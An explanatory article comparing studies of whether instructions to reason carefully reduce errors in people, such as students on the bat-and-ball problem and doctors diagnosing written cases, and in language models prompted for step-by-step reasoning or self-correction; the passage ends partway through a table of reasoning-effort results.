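# Do instructions to reason carefully reduce errors in people and in language models?

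## What counts as careful reasoning and how its effect is measured

Careful reasoning means working on a question for longer, or in more steps, than a first answer takes. Teachers and managers recommend it to reduce mistakes, and psychologists have tested it as a form of debiasing, which is any intervention meant to reduce a systematic error in judgment. People who build and use language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) now put much the same advice in their prompts, such as "think step by step", "check your answer" or "look for the flaw". Researchers can test the advice the same way in people and models, by counting errors with and without it. The result depends a good deal on what the instruction makes the reasoner do and which answers are used for comparison.

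The best-known test question is the bat-and-ball problem. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? The ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05, but almost everyone first thinks of 10 cents for the ball. At that price, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together would cost $1.20. The psychologist Shane Frederick gave the problem to students, and 47 of 93 at Princeton and 164 of 293 at the University of Michigan got it wrong, according to Kahneman's Nobel Prize lecture, *Maps of Bounded Rationality* (2002).

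In a pilot for Lawson, Larrick and Soll's *Comparing fast thinking and slow thinking* (2020), 88 people answered once with whatever came to mind and then again after reflecting. Eight were right the first time and 28 the second, which is a large gain, but about two thirds were still wrong.

Earlier language models made the same mistake. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2022) tested GPT-3, OpenAI's model at the time, on 150 new puzzles with tempting wrong answers. A third of them copied the bat-and-ball structure. In one, the model has to work out the price of a camera that is $1 cheaper than a potato, given that the pair costs $1.40. GPT-3 answered 5% of the 150 puzzles correctly and gave the tempting answer to 80%. When the researchers added "Let's use algebra to solve this problem", an instruction similar to the better-known "think step by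 step", correct answers rose to 28% and tempting ones fell to 29%. Other wrong answers rose from 15% to 43%. Tempting answers therefore fell by 51 percentage points, while correct answers rose by only 23.

### Fast and slow thinking in people

Kahneman explained results like the students' with dual-process theory, which divides thinking into two modes. System 1 is fast, automatic and effortless, and produces the answer of 10 cents. System 2 is slow and effortful and can follow rules. On Kahneman's account, it also monitors System 1's answers, but so loosely that a plausible wrong one often gets through. This implies that people who answer 5 cents first thought of 10 cents and then corrected it. De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, reviews evidence against this from studies that collect two answers to each problem. People give the first answer quickly, under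 a deadline or while holding something in memory, and the second after unlimited time to think. Those whose final answer was right had usually been right the first time, and deliberation rarely turned a wrong answer into a right one. De Neys grants that no deadline can exclude all deliberation from a first answer, so such experiments can weaken the older view but cannot refute it.

Corrections are rare as a share of all answers, but they seem to be how most of the successful solvers in one small two-answer study learned to get the problem right. In *Do we de-bias ourselves* (Raoelison and De Neys, 2019), 62 people worked through 50 versions of the bat-and-ball problem, with five seconds for the first answer. Thirty-eight stayed mostly wrong throughout, in both their fast and slow answers. Of the 24 who did well, only five gave correct fast answers from the beginning. Most of the others worked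 the answer out slowly once or twice and gave it quickly from then on.

Slow answers are also wrong more often than the popular version of the theory suggests. *The formation and revision of intuitions* (Meyer and Frederick, 2023) reports 59 studies with 72,310 participants, mostly on this problem. The wrong intuition often survived whatever reflection the researchers could induce, and many people kept to it even when shown simple arithmetic that contradicted it.

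### Written reasoning in a language model

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It runs all the text so far through its layers once and computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text, and repeats the process. Hagendorff and colleagues compare a single pass to System 1 because it runs in one direction and doesn't allow reconsidering. But each new pass also processes the tokens already written, so the text can serve as external memory, as a notepad does for a person.

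A direct answer has no written reasoning before it, so in the potato and camera problem the model must produce the price from the question alone. If the model first writes x + (x + 1.00) = 1.40 and then 2x = 0.40, the pass that produces the price has 2x = 0.40 among its inputs and only has to divide by two. A mistaken line also becomes an input, which may be part of why GPT-3's algebra produced so many new wrong answers.

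Direct answers can also be accurate. When Hagendorff and colleagues put 30 solved examples before each bat-and-ball puzzle, GPT-3's direct answers went from 0% to about 78% correct. This improvement seems similar to that of the people who worked the problem out once and then answered it immediately.

A chain of thought is text in which a model works through a question before answering. GPT-3's was prompted by a request for algebra in the question, and without that request the model gave only an answer. A reasoning model writes a chain of thought by default because its developers trained it to. Typically they gave it problems with checkable answers and rewarded attempts that ended correctly, which shaped the reasoning as well as the answer. The resulting text often contains false starts and checks of earlier lines. Many reasoning models have a setting for how much they write. Because these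 models already work step by step, results from GPT-3's time are a poor guide to what telling a model to think step by step will do now.

### Four instructions

"Reason carefully" can stand for at least four requests.

The simplest instruction is to take longer. Lawson and colleagues told their slow group to "take all the time you want to actively reflect" on each problem and to answer only after reflecting deeply. This asks people to slow down but doesn't specify how to use the time. The instruction hardly applies to a language model in this form, because a model can't pause to think between tokens and gets more computation by writing more of them.

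A request to show the steps, like the line about algebra, specifies the form of the work. It applies before there is an answer to defend or attack.

Checking starts from an existing answer. For example, a prompt in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help* (2026) tells the model to act as a critic, to assume neither that the proposed answer is right nor that it is wrong, and to flag an error only if it can name a specific one. Researchers call it self-correction when a model reviews and revises its own answer. Self-correction is unaided if the model gets no new information from tools, tests or people.

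Unlike a neutral instruction, an instruction to argue against an answer asks for the case for a different one. Marginal Revolution's *The Bat the Ball and the Hopeless* (2023) reprints a mild version of this instruction, which Meyer and Frederick's studies used with the bat-and-ball problem. The prices are a hundred times higher than in the original problem, so the tempting answer is $10. Before responding, people must consider whether the answer could be $5, which is correct.

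Real instructions often ask for more than one kind of careful reasoning. Another of Meyer and Frederick's variants, which the website Upworthy quotes, warned people that many miss the problem because they do not take the time to check. Because this warning asks people both to take time and to check, we cannot tell which of the two produced the small improvement that followed.

### Three kinds of error

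An error of inference happens when someone has everything needed to answer a question but still draws the wrong conclusion. The bat-and-ball error seems to be of this kind for most adults. Raoelison and De Neys included control problems that left out the words "more than", so that simple subtraction gave the right answer. People got 99% of these right after reflection, so they were paying attention and could subtract. The real problem requires only high-school algebra.

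Other errors come from missing knowledge. The missing knowledge may be a fact, such as the year a bridge opened, or a rule of inference, such as that two events together are never more likely than one of them alone. Someone who does not know this rule may judge that a shy man is more likely to be a librarian who reads poetry than a librarian, and more reflection may only make them more confident. To test whether people know the rule, Lawson and colleagues used a question with no tempting wrong answer. They asked whether Sally's car is more likely to be green, or to be green and have Bluetooth speakers. People who get this wrong probably lack the rule, while those who get it right but fail a version with a tempting wrong answer know the rule and did not apply it.

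Faulty inference and missing knowledge both tend to produce bias, which is error in the same direction each time. Noise is error that varies from one attempt to the next. A tired person adding a column of figures makes noisy errors, and so does a language model when its software picks each token partly at random, as is common. Asking the same question several times and taking the most frequent answer removes most of the noise but not the bias.

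### Fixes and breaks

A second look can do two things to the error rate. It can make wrong answers right, and it can make right answers wrong. Let *a* be the share of first answers that are right. The fix rate *f* is the share of wrong answers that the second look makes right, and the break rate *b* is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. Accuracy after the review is then

*a* + (1 − *a*)*f* − *ab*

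This is arithmetic, so it holds for any reviewer, human or machine. The review helps if (1 − *a*)*f* is larger than *ab*, or equivalently if *f*/*b* exceeds *a*/(1 − *a*).

Suppose a reviewer fixes 10% of wrong answers and breaks 2% of right ones. If 900 of 1,000 answers are right at first, the reviewer fixes 10 and breaks 18, so accuracy falls from 0.9 to 0.892. If only 500 are right, the same reviewer fixes 50 and breaks 10, so accuracy rises from 0.5 to 0.54. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) gives the ratio of fix rate to break rate needed to avoid lowering accuracy as 3 when 75% of first answers are right and 19 when 95% are. At 95%, a reviewer who breaks more than one in 19 right answers lowers accuracy even if they fix every error.

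Real models show the same effect. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions*, Zhang (2026) had 29 models with downloadable weights revise their own answers unaided. The table lists three of those cases, with rates calculated from Zhang's counts, alongside the two invented ones. GSM8K is a set of school arithmetic problems, and BoolQ is a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages.

| Case | Right at first | Fix rate | Break rate | *f*/*b* | Ratio needed | Right after review |
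|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, strong start | 90% | 10% | 2% | 5 | 9 | 89.2% |
| Invented, weak start | 50% | 10% | 2% | 5 | 1 | 54% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | 1.8 | 0.2 | 43.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 6.4 | 8.4 | 88.2% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, GSM8K | 92.5% | 27.3% | 2.5% | 10.7 | 12.3 | 92.2% |

The two Llama models have the same fix rate, but the smaller one breaks right answers more than three times as often. It still gains 25 points, while the larger one loses a point, because the smaller model had so few right answers to break. The experiment cut short about half of the first chains of thought from Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a reasoning model, so the last row doesn't fairly show what it can do with room to finish.

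A high fix rate alone is weak evidence that a review finds mistakes, because noise can produce one. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) treats each answer as one random draw, which suggests a simple check. If a model has a 90% chance of getting any question right and "reviews" its work by answering afresh, it will fix 90% of its wrong answers and break 10% of its right ones. The ratio of the fix rate to the break rate is then 9, which is the break-even point, so accuracy doesn't change. A review has to beat the break-even ratio before anyone can credit it with finding mistakes.

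A model's fix and break rates also depend on the prompt. When Yang and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B to look for errors instead of simply asking the question again, its fix rate, averaged over three tests, rose from 29% to 49%, and its break rate rose from 9% to 32%.

Many published studies give only the totals before and after, which hide both rates. Reitich reworks an older result in which GPT-4 went from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183 after reviewing them. GPT-4 may have fixed none of its nine errors and made eight right answers wrong, or fixed all nine and made 17 right answers wrong. The pilot by Lawson and colleagues gives a narrower range for the share of errors fixed, because so few people were right at first. Reflection fixed between 20 and 28 of the 80 wrong answers.

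### The unhurried comparison

For a long time, experiments on thinking speed compared a hurried group either with a slow group or with people working at their own pace. Hurried people usually did worse, but the harm of being rushed could explain the whole gap between hurried and slow groups. Testing whether slowing down helps requires comparing a group told to be slow with one that works at its own pace. Lawson and colleagues knew of no earlier study of decision problems that had both of these groups alongside a hurried one.

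In one study, each participant answered 12 problems while hurried, left to their own pace, or told to slow down. The hurried group got 52.2% right, the self-paced group 58.9%, and the slow group 61.6%. The slow group beat the hurried group by more than nine points, but nearly seven of those points arose because hurrying lowered accuracy relative to the self-paced group. The instruction to slow down accounts for less than three points, and whether that gain was statistically distinguishable from zero depended on how the researchers set up the analysis.

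The same caution applies to the two-answer studies, which hurry the first answer by design, and to experiments on models. When Hagendorff and colleagues told GPT-4 to give the shortest possible answer without explaining, its score on their puzzles fell from 95% to 88%. Without that instruction, it had written out some reasoning for 84% of the puzzles. The seven-point drop therefore measures the effect of forbidding the reasoning, and doesn't show whether an instruction to reason more would have improved on the model's unprompted answers.

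## What happens when people are told to slow down

The slow group's gain of less than three points comes from an experiment that also measured what people knew beforehand, which helps explain why the gain was so small. In October 2019, Lawson and colleagues recruited 1,706 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Participants first took tests of reflection, numeracy and statistical knowledge. At least a day later, they answered 12 problems, two for each of six well-known statistical errors. The researchers randomly assigned 746 people to work at their own pace, 240 to answer fast, 237 to reflect deeply before answering, and 248 to work for a possible 50-cent bonus. The other 235 answered every problem twice, first fast and then after reflection, bringing the total across all groups to 23,292 answers.

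Everyone outside the own-pace group also wrote down thoughts about their instruction, rated their willingness to follow it, and saw a reminder with each problem. The instructions changed people's speed, with a typical time per problem of 25 seconds in the fast group, 33 in the own-pace group and 41 in the slow group. The supplement by Lawson and colleagues gives the share of right answers for each kind of problem.

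| Error | Example of the mistake | Fast | Own pace | Slow | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction fallacy | Ranking two things together as likelier than one of them | 35% | 39% | 42% | 42% |
| Probability matching | Sometimes betting on the rarer card in a deck instead of always on the commoner one | 30% | 36% | 38% | 34% |
| Default bias | Refusing a vaccine with a 5% risk of death that removes a 10% risk | 72% | 71% | 73% | 76% |
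| Base-rate neglect | Ignoring that only 10% of a group are engineers when judging one member | 63% | 71% | 77% | 77% |
| Denominator neglect | Preferring a tray with 4 winning marbles in 50 to one with 1 in 10 | 55% | 69% | 71% | 70% |
| Covariation error | Judging a drug without counting every outcome, treated and untreated | 59% | 67% | 69% | 64% |

The slow group beat the own-pace group on all six problems, though by only two or three points on five of them. The six-point gain on base rates depends on the researchers' decision to count any answer from 0 to 20% as correct, and they were reluctant to read much into that gain. Hurrying lowered scores most, by 14 points, on the marbles problem, which requires a little arithmetic.

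Lawson and colleagues call the evidence for a benefit from slow thinking equivocal. After they adjusted for reflection and numeracy scores, the slow instruction raised the odds of a right answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) by about 17%, which was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). But the slow group already knew slightly more statistics, averaging 9.46 out of 12 on the earlier questions about statistical rules, against 9.21 for the own-pace group. Adjusting for that difference as well reduces the estimate to 9%, with a margin of error from a 5% decrease to a 26% increase. The fast instruction lowered the odds by about 30% in both analyses.

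Perhaps the slow group didn't try very hard, since reflecting is more work than hurrying. Excluding the participants who said they had followed their instructions least changed the results little. Excluding the fastest and slowest fifths of participants raised the estimated benefit of the slow instruction from 17% to 27% and lowered the estimated harm from the fast one from 31% to 25%, so the two effects look much closer in size than in the main results. However, this second analysis removes people partly according to how they responded to the instruction, so the remaining groups may not be comparable.

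The people who answered twice got 50.7% right when they answered quickly and 59.1% after reflecting, almost the same as the 58.9% in the group that worked at its own pace. Reflecting recovered the accuracy lost to rushing but produced no measurable gain over working at one's own pace.

### The Linda problem

Lawson and colleagues use a problem that Amos Tversky and Kahneman published in 1983 to explain why reflection might have so little effect. People read that Linda is 31, bright and outspoken, and that she studied philosophy, cared about discrimination and went on anti-nuclear demonstrations. They then rank how likely it is that she is a bank teller, that she is active in the feminist movement, and that she is both. Most people rank "both" above "bank teller". This breaks the conjunction rule, which says that two things can't be more likely together than either is alone, because every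 feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

The standard explanation is that people judge how well each description fits Linda and give that as its probability. Slowing down may help someone who knows the rule notice the conflict, but someone who doesn't know it will only compare Linda with their idea of a bank teller more carefully. Lawson and colleagues call such knowledge inferential rules, and each of their six kinds of problem required a different one.

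The researchers measured which rules each person knew with plain questions like the one about Sally's car, two for each rule. In the own-pace group, people who missed both questions on a rule solved 26.5% of the problems that needed it, while people who got both right solved 68.5%. That 42-point gap is much larger than any effect of the instructions. Some of it must reflect general ability, because knowing one of the other rules went with a gap of 30.7 points. Still, when the researchers included the matching rule and another rule picked at random in the same statistical model, the matching rule counted for about three times as much.

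A reflective disposition also helped more when people knew the relevant rule. The researchers measured disposition mainly with the Cognitive Reflection Test, three questions with tempting wrong answers, including the bat-and-ball problem. Each additional correct answer on this test was associated with 9.5 points higher accuracy, about the same as the difference between the fast and slow groups. Based on the published coefficients, one more correct answer on the reflection test raised the odds of solving a problem by about 4% for someone who had missed both questions on the matching rule, and by about 23% for someone who had answered both correctly.

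This fits the explanation if the test measures a habit of reflecting, but researchers disagree about whether it does. Attali and Bar-Hillel (2020), whom Lawson and colleagues cite, argue that it measures mathematical ability. If so, the result may only mean that people who are good at mathematics make better use of the rules they know.

The instruction to slow down tests the explanation more directly, and the results didn't support it. The slow instruction helped people who knew the matching rule no more than people who didn't. The estimated difference was almost exactly zero, although the study could have missed a modest one. There was weak evidence (p = 0.08) that the fast instruction did more harm to people who knew the rule. This may be because people who know a rule usually manage to apply it at their own pace, so eight more seconds help them little, while hurrying takes away time they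 were using. The data don't establish this explanation.

Better support comes from a study by Enke and colleagues (2020), summarised by Lawson and colleagues, that offered people in Nairobi the equivalent of a month's salary for right answers. This was far more than the 50-cent bonus, which did about as much as the slow instruction, with 60.6% of answers right. People took about 40% longer, but accuracy stayed largely the same on five of the six tasks. On the sixth, the Cognitive Reflection Test, it rose from around 35% to 48%. Most adults know the arithmetic needed for that test's bat-and-ball problem, so extra effort could help them. Accuracy did not improve on the base-rate task, where many people may simply not have known how to use the figures.

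### Doctors who take longer

Medical teachers give doctors the same advice, because a common theory blames wrong diagnoses on hasty, intuitive thinking. *The Etiology of Diagnostic Errors* (Norman, Sherbino and colleagues, 2014) tested this advice on residents (doctors in specialist training) at three Canadian medical schools. Each resident diagnosed 20 written cases on a computer. In 2010 the researchers asked 96 residents to be as quick as possible without making mistakes, and in 2011 they asked 108 to be careful, thorough and reflective. The careful group took 89 seconds per case, compared with 69 for the quick group, but got about the same share right (45.0% compared with 44.5%).

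Those two groups came from successive years, so a weaker group in 2011 could have hidden a benefit. *Disrupting Diagnostic Reasoning* (Monteiro, Sherbino and colleagues, 2015) dealt with this by assigning the instructions at random to 152 residents and 46 experienced emergency physicians. The slow instruction raised the average time from 55 to 73 seconds and again had no effect on accuracy. The experienced physicians were much more accurate than the residents, getting 71% right in 54 seconds compared with 43% in 65 seconds.

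Neither study had a group working at its own pace. This makes the result more convincing, because comparing against hurried doctors should exaggerate any benefit of slowing down, yet neither study found one.

In one trial, a checklist more specific than "be careful" did not measurably improve accuracy among doctors and medical students. O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, built the checklist around the word SLOW. After each case, participants using it were asked whether they were sure, what was lacking, whether the opposite could be true, and what the worst case would be. Each of the ten cases contained a trap for a particular bias. Participants got an average of 2.8 cases right with the checklist and 3.1 without it. Given the margin of error, the checklist could have raised the average by about half a case at most.

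But the trial has serious weaknesses. Of the 300 people who began, only 76 gave usable answers, less than half the number the researchers had planned for. The checklist also barely slowed people down. The group using it took about 25 minutes in total and the other group about 23, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers suspected that some people just clicked through the prompts. In separate interviews, doctors who used the checklist while thinking aloud felt that it made them more thoughtful and accurate, which is a reason to be wary of judging such tools by users' impressions.

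In *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine*, Hartigan, Brooks and colleagues (2020) considered these three trials and concluded that slowing down has not yet proved effective. All three trials used written cases, and there is little evidence from real wards. In the pilot study *Diagnostic Reboot* (Walayat, Chaucer and colleagues, 2021), residents were supposed to stop and rethink any case that was still unclear after a day in hospital. They did so for seven patients in three months, and many residents said they had thought of it but had no time.

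Time pressure does harm diagnosis. In *Does time pressure have a negative effect on diagnostic accuracy?* (2016), Alqahtani, Rotgans and colleagues gave eight cases to 42 senior residents in Saudi Arabia and told 23 of them after every case that they were behind schedule. Those 23 spent 96 seconds per case, compared with 152 for the others, and their average score was 0.33, compared with 0.51. In a later randomised experiment, reported in *Factors underlying suboptimal diagnostic performance in physicians under time pressure* (Alqahtani, Rotgans and Mamede, 2018), residents under pressure again did worse and came up with fewer possible diagnoses.

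Hooftman, Olson and colleagues (2025), in *Time pressure in diagnosing written clinical cases*, distinguished the effect of having less time from the effect of feeling short of time. A tighter limit lowered accuracy. Telling residents that they had too little time made them feel pressured and less confident but had no detectable effect on their accuracy.

The pattern in medicine looks much like the one in Lawson and colleagues' experiment. Doctors do clearly worse when they lose time they need, but there is little sign that they do better when they take more. This may also be why the quick groups in the Canadian studies did no worse than the slow ones. They worked only about a quarter faster, which probably left them enough time, whereas the residents in Saudi Arabia cut their time by more than a third.

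### Why quick diagnoses are more often right

Some researchers have suggested that fast reasoning underlies good diagnosis. In both of Norman and colleagues' groups, wrong diagnoses took an average of 17 seconds longer than right ones. One possible reason was that better doctors are also faster. Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2021), in *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, ruled this out by comparing each resident's times for right and wrong diagnoses. They gave eight cases to 117 residents in the Netherlands and the United States, who took an average of 115 seconds when they were right and 129 when they were wrong.

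This doesn't mean that going faster would have made them more accurate, because easy cases are both quicker to diagnose and easier to get right. That produces the same correlation even if speed has no effect on accuracy. Suppose half of a doctor's cases are easy, take 100 seconds each, and are diagnosed correctly 90% of the time. The other half are hard, take 140 seconds each, and are diagnosed correctly 40% of the time. Correct diagnoses will then average 112 seconds and wrong ones 134.

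Staal and colleagues doubt that difficulty explains the whole gap, because residents judged their own accuracy poorly and so were unlikely to have known when to speed up. But this calculation compared each resident's average confidence with their average accuracy. It shows that more confident residents were not more accurate, but it doesn't test whether a resident can tell an easy case from a hard one. The study's other results suggest that residents could, which supports difficulty as the explanation. Before they learned the answers, residents were about 12 points out of 100 more confident in the diagnoses that turned out right, and they rated those cases about 9 points less complex.

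The study also provides little evidence about the errors that the advice to slow down is meant to prevent. Staal and colleagues tried to plant wrong diagnoses in residents' minds by showing them similar cases first, but this did not measurably change their answers. Twenty-eight residents did give a planted diagnosis at some point, and they took 115 seconds over it, the same as for right answers, compared with 136 seconds for other errors. There were too few cases to be sure, but a tempting wrong diagnosis may come as quickly as a right one.

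Hess, Lipner and Thompson (2013) found the opposite correlation in residents' answers to 80 diagnosis questions on a medical certification exam. Slower first responses and more changes of answer went with more correct diagnoses. This doesn't settle the matter either, because residents who take more care in an exam may also have studied more for it. Only an experiment that changes people's speed can separate these explanations, and the randomised trial by Monteiro and colleagues found no effect in either direction.

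Pelaccia, Sherbino and colleagues (2025) argue that research does not support teaching emergency doctors to correct their intuitions with analysis. They describe an alternative view in which the same knowledge drives both fast and slow reasoning, so a doctor who lacks that knowledge will make mistakes at either speed. This view fits well with the results for the emergency physicians, who were both faster and more accurate than the residents. It also fits a finding reported by Hartigan and colleagues that conscious deliberation over complex cases improved residents' diagnoses but made medical students' diagnoses worse.

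### Instructions to think logically

Some instructions work better than "slow down". Lawson and colleagues list five studies, published between 1994 and 2010, that compared people told to think logically with people given no such instruction. The instruction improved performance on formal logic problems.

The earliest of the five, by Evans and colleagues, concerned belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable. An example is the argument that all birds have feathers and penguins have feathers, so penguins are birds. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow, since the same reasoning would show that a feather duster is a bird. A person who spends longer on the question "Is this a good argument?" may only become surer that penguins are birds. An instruction to judge only whether the conclusion must follow directs that person to set this knowledge aside.

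The main difference from the slow-down trials is probably that logic instructions specify the standard an answer has to meet, while an instruction to reflect deeply leaves people with whatever standard they were already using. Part of the improvement may come from clearing up a misunderstanding, if some people had thought the question was whether the conclusion was true. The problems also differ. Many people can see that an argument doesn't follow once they check for it, but someone who has never learned the conjunction rule won't discover it by looking harder.

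Instructions can also tell people to use their time to justify an answer. Hartigan and colleagues describe a format for presenting cases that helps medical students lay out their reasoning. The students considered more possible diagnoses and gave more reasons for their decisions, but it is still unclear whether they also became more accurate. The same review mentions a checklist that did improve medical students' decisions in written cases, so the poor result for SLOW does not rule out every such tool.

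Lawson and colleagues also accept that a plain reminder might help where people normally decide in a split second, since their own participants already spent half a minute on each problem. Their example is a study of Covid-19 misinformation on social media by Pennycook and colleagues (2020), in which a simple prompt helped people tell false news from true. Lawson and colleagues describe the prompt as encouragement to slow down, but Pennycook and colleagues call it an accuracy nudge. If the second description is right, the prompt worked more like the logic instructions, by reminding people of a standard they could already apply.

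## What step-by-step reasoning adds in language models

People answering at their own pace can work on a problem in their heads before they answer, so telling them to slow down adds only a little to the thinking they already do. A language model that gives a direct answer has no such chance to work on the problem first. Telling it to think step by step could therefore help it much more than "take your time" helps a person, unless it would have written out its steps anyway.

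### Why intermediate steps help

Suppose a shop receives 48 crates of 36 bottles, finds 150 bottles broken and packs the rest into boxes of six. How many boxes does it fill? Multiplying 48 by 36 gives 1,728, subtracting 150 gives 1,578, and dividing by 6 gives 263.

A model that answers directly has to compute 263 in one pass through a fixed number of layers. Each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed. The division needs the result of the subtraction, which needs the result of the multiplication, so the model has to fit all three into its layers in that order. A long enough series of such operations won't fit, even if the model can do each one separately.

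With a chain of thought, the model can write 48 × 30 = 1,440, then 48 × 6 = 288, then 1,728, 1,578 and 263. As in the potato and camera problem, each pass can build on the partial results already written, so no single pass has to do the whole calculation. Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, review evidence that reasoning models use about as much of their depth as the ordinary models they were built from. Their improvement seems to come from writing longer text, not from deeper computation for each token.

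If this is right, step-by-step reasoning should help most on problems that need many operations in sequence. It should help much less when the answer takes a single step or when the model lacks a necessary fact that can't be calculated.

### Early results

In 2022, Wei and colleagues put a few word problems with worked solutions before each new question, and the models followed the same format. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, rose from 16% to 47%, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). That year, Kojima and colleagues found that the worked examples weren't essential. Adding the same sentence, "Let's think step by step", to every task also improved performance significantly on many problems.

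Models changed quickly after that in how they answered puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Hagendorff and colleagues gave 150 of these puzzles to people and to a series of OpenAI models. The early, small models mostly failed in odd ways and gave the tempting answer less than 5% of the time. The largest GPT-3 models gave it 70% to 90% of the time, compared with 55% for people. The tempting answers nearly disappeared in later models. GPT-3.5, the first ChatGPT model, got 59% of the puzzles right and GPT-4 got about 95%, compared with 38% for people.

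Both ChatGPT models usually wrote out their reasoning without being asked, but this explains only part of the improvement. When the researchers forbade reasoning, GPT-4 lost only seven points and GPT-3.5's score hardly changed, so training had improved their direct answers too.

GPT-3 gave the wrong answers that tempt people, and current models sometimes make a similar mistake by giving the textbook answer to a riddle that has been changed. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. In about 8% of the wrong answers, the model had solved the well-known version of a puzzle and missed a changed detail, or had accepted a false premise.

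### Which tasks benefit

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, report that a chain of thought helps language models mainly with mathematics, logic and symbolic tasks, such as sorting words or tracking where an object ends up. They went through 4,642 papers from three conferences and found 110 that compared a chain of thought with a direct answer, in 1,218 comparisons altogether. The average gain was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, average accuracy was 56.8% with a chain of thought and 56.1% without.

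They then tested 14 models on 20 sets of questions. Step-by-step reasoning raised scores by up to 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, a harder set, but gave little or no gain on reading comprehension or common sense. One commonsense question asks where on a river you could catch water in an upright cup on a sunny day. The answer is a waterfall, and there are few intermediate steps to write down.

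MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects, includes questions that require calculation and questions that don't. Sprague and colleagues separated them by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's response. Questions with an equals sign accounted for as much as 95% of the total gain from step-by-step reasoning. For the rest, a direct answer was almost as accurate. An equals sign is a reasonable marker of calculation, though this sorting depends partly on how the model approached the question.

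To find out why step-by-step reasoning helps with calculation, the researchers separated planning a solution from carrying it out. In one GSM8K problem, Courtney says there were 48 people and Kelly says this overstates the number by 20%. The plan is to solve 1.2 × *n* = 48, and carrying it out gives 40. Models that wrote a plan as a short program and then answered directly got only a small part of the gain from step-by-step reasoning. They got most of it when they also worked through the plan in writing. Results were usually better still when a Python interpreter or a logic solver carried out the plan. A chain of thought therefore seems to help mainly by carrying out steps, which ordinary software can often do more reliably.

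The exceptions included StrategyQA, a set of everyday questions designed to need several steps each, on which ten of the 14 models gained, and a set that includes murder mysteries, on which six gained. The comparison also favours chain of thought, which uses more computation than a direct answer. Sprague and colleagues note that a fair test would give the direct method the same amount of computation, for instance by combining answers to several prompts. Such a test would probably shrink the 0.7-point gain outside mathematics and logic further.

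These results resemble the human ones in one respect, since instructions to think logically also helped people with formal logic problems, but the reasons probably differ. People learned from the instruction which standard to apply, while the model mainly gained a place to record intermediate steps.

### When the instruction stops adding much

In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested the instruction on newer models. They gave five ordinary models and three reasoning models the 198 multiple-choice questions in GPQA Diamond, which cover biology, physics and chemistry at PhD level. Each model answered every question 25 times under each of three prompts. One prompt told it to answer directly "without any explanation or thinking", another told it to think step by step, and the third gave neither instruction.

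Thinking step by step raised the average accuracy of the ordinary models compared with the direct prompt. The gains ranged from 4.4 points for GPT-4o-mini, which could be due to chance, to 13.5 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. But the share of questions that a model answered correctly all 25 times often fell. It dropped by 17.2 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro, didn't change significantly for GPT-4o, and rose by 10.1 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

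Step-by-step reasoning can raise a model's average accuracy while reducing the number of questions it gets right every time. Suppose a model answers one question correctly in 25 of 25 attempts and another in 5 of 25. If reasoning changes these to 24 and 15, average accuracy rises from 60% to 78%, but the model no longer gets either question right every time. One likely source of the extra variation is that a chain of thought contains many more tokens than a single-letter answer, so there are more places where a random choice can change the answer. Taking the most frequent of several answers should remove much of this variation.

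The direct prompt is also an unusual baseline, because it forbids reasoning that most of these models write out anyway. When Meincke and colleagues removed that restriction, many models wrote out some reasoning without being asked, and asking for steps then made little difference. The gains of 4 to 14 points therefore largely measure the harm done by forbidding reasoning, just as the gap between hurried and slow groups of people largely measures the harm done by hurrying them.

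The instruction to reason step by step added little to the accuracy of reasoning models, which already reason before they answer. Average accuracy rose by 2.9 points for o3-mini and 3.1 points for o4-mini. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it fell by 3.3 points, and the share of perfect scores fell by 13.1 points. Responses took 20% to 80% longer.

Developers now largely train models to reason step by step without being told to. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) attributes the unprompted steps to training data full of worked solutions, and suggests that asking for steps may even conflict with how a specialised model has learned to work.

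### How much reasoning to allow

Users of current models can set the amount of reasoning more directly. *Exstill* (2026) describes Claude's effort levels, which range from low to max, and Gemini's thinking levels. So users now usually choose between less and more reasoning, and several 2026 tests compare the two on the same questions.

Kelly and colleagues used the strictest score. They wrote four versions of each question, gave the model four tries at each version, and gave it credit only if all 16 answers were right. If the tries are independent, a model with a 97% chance of being right on each try will get credit 61% of the time. At 99%, it will get credit 85% of the time. Large gains on this score can therefore come from small improvements on single tries.

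The other tests are harder. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) tests whether models can sort out conflicting instructions of different rank. *CaveBench* (2026) uses six-step questions about physical apparatus in images, and *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) has 85 visual tasks on which people do far better than models.

| Test | Model | Less reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
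| Kelly and colleagues | Gemini 4 Carbon | 63.1% (low) | 80.5% (high) |
| Kelly and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 35.3% (low) | 67.6% (highest) |
| *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* | GPT-5.4 | 15.5% (none) | 60.9% (high) |
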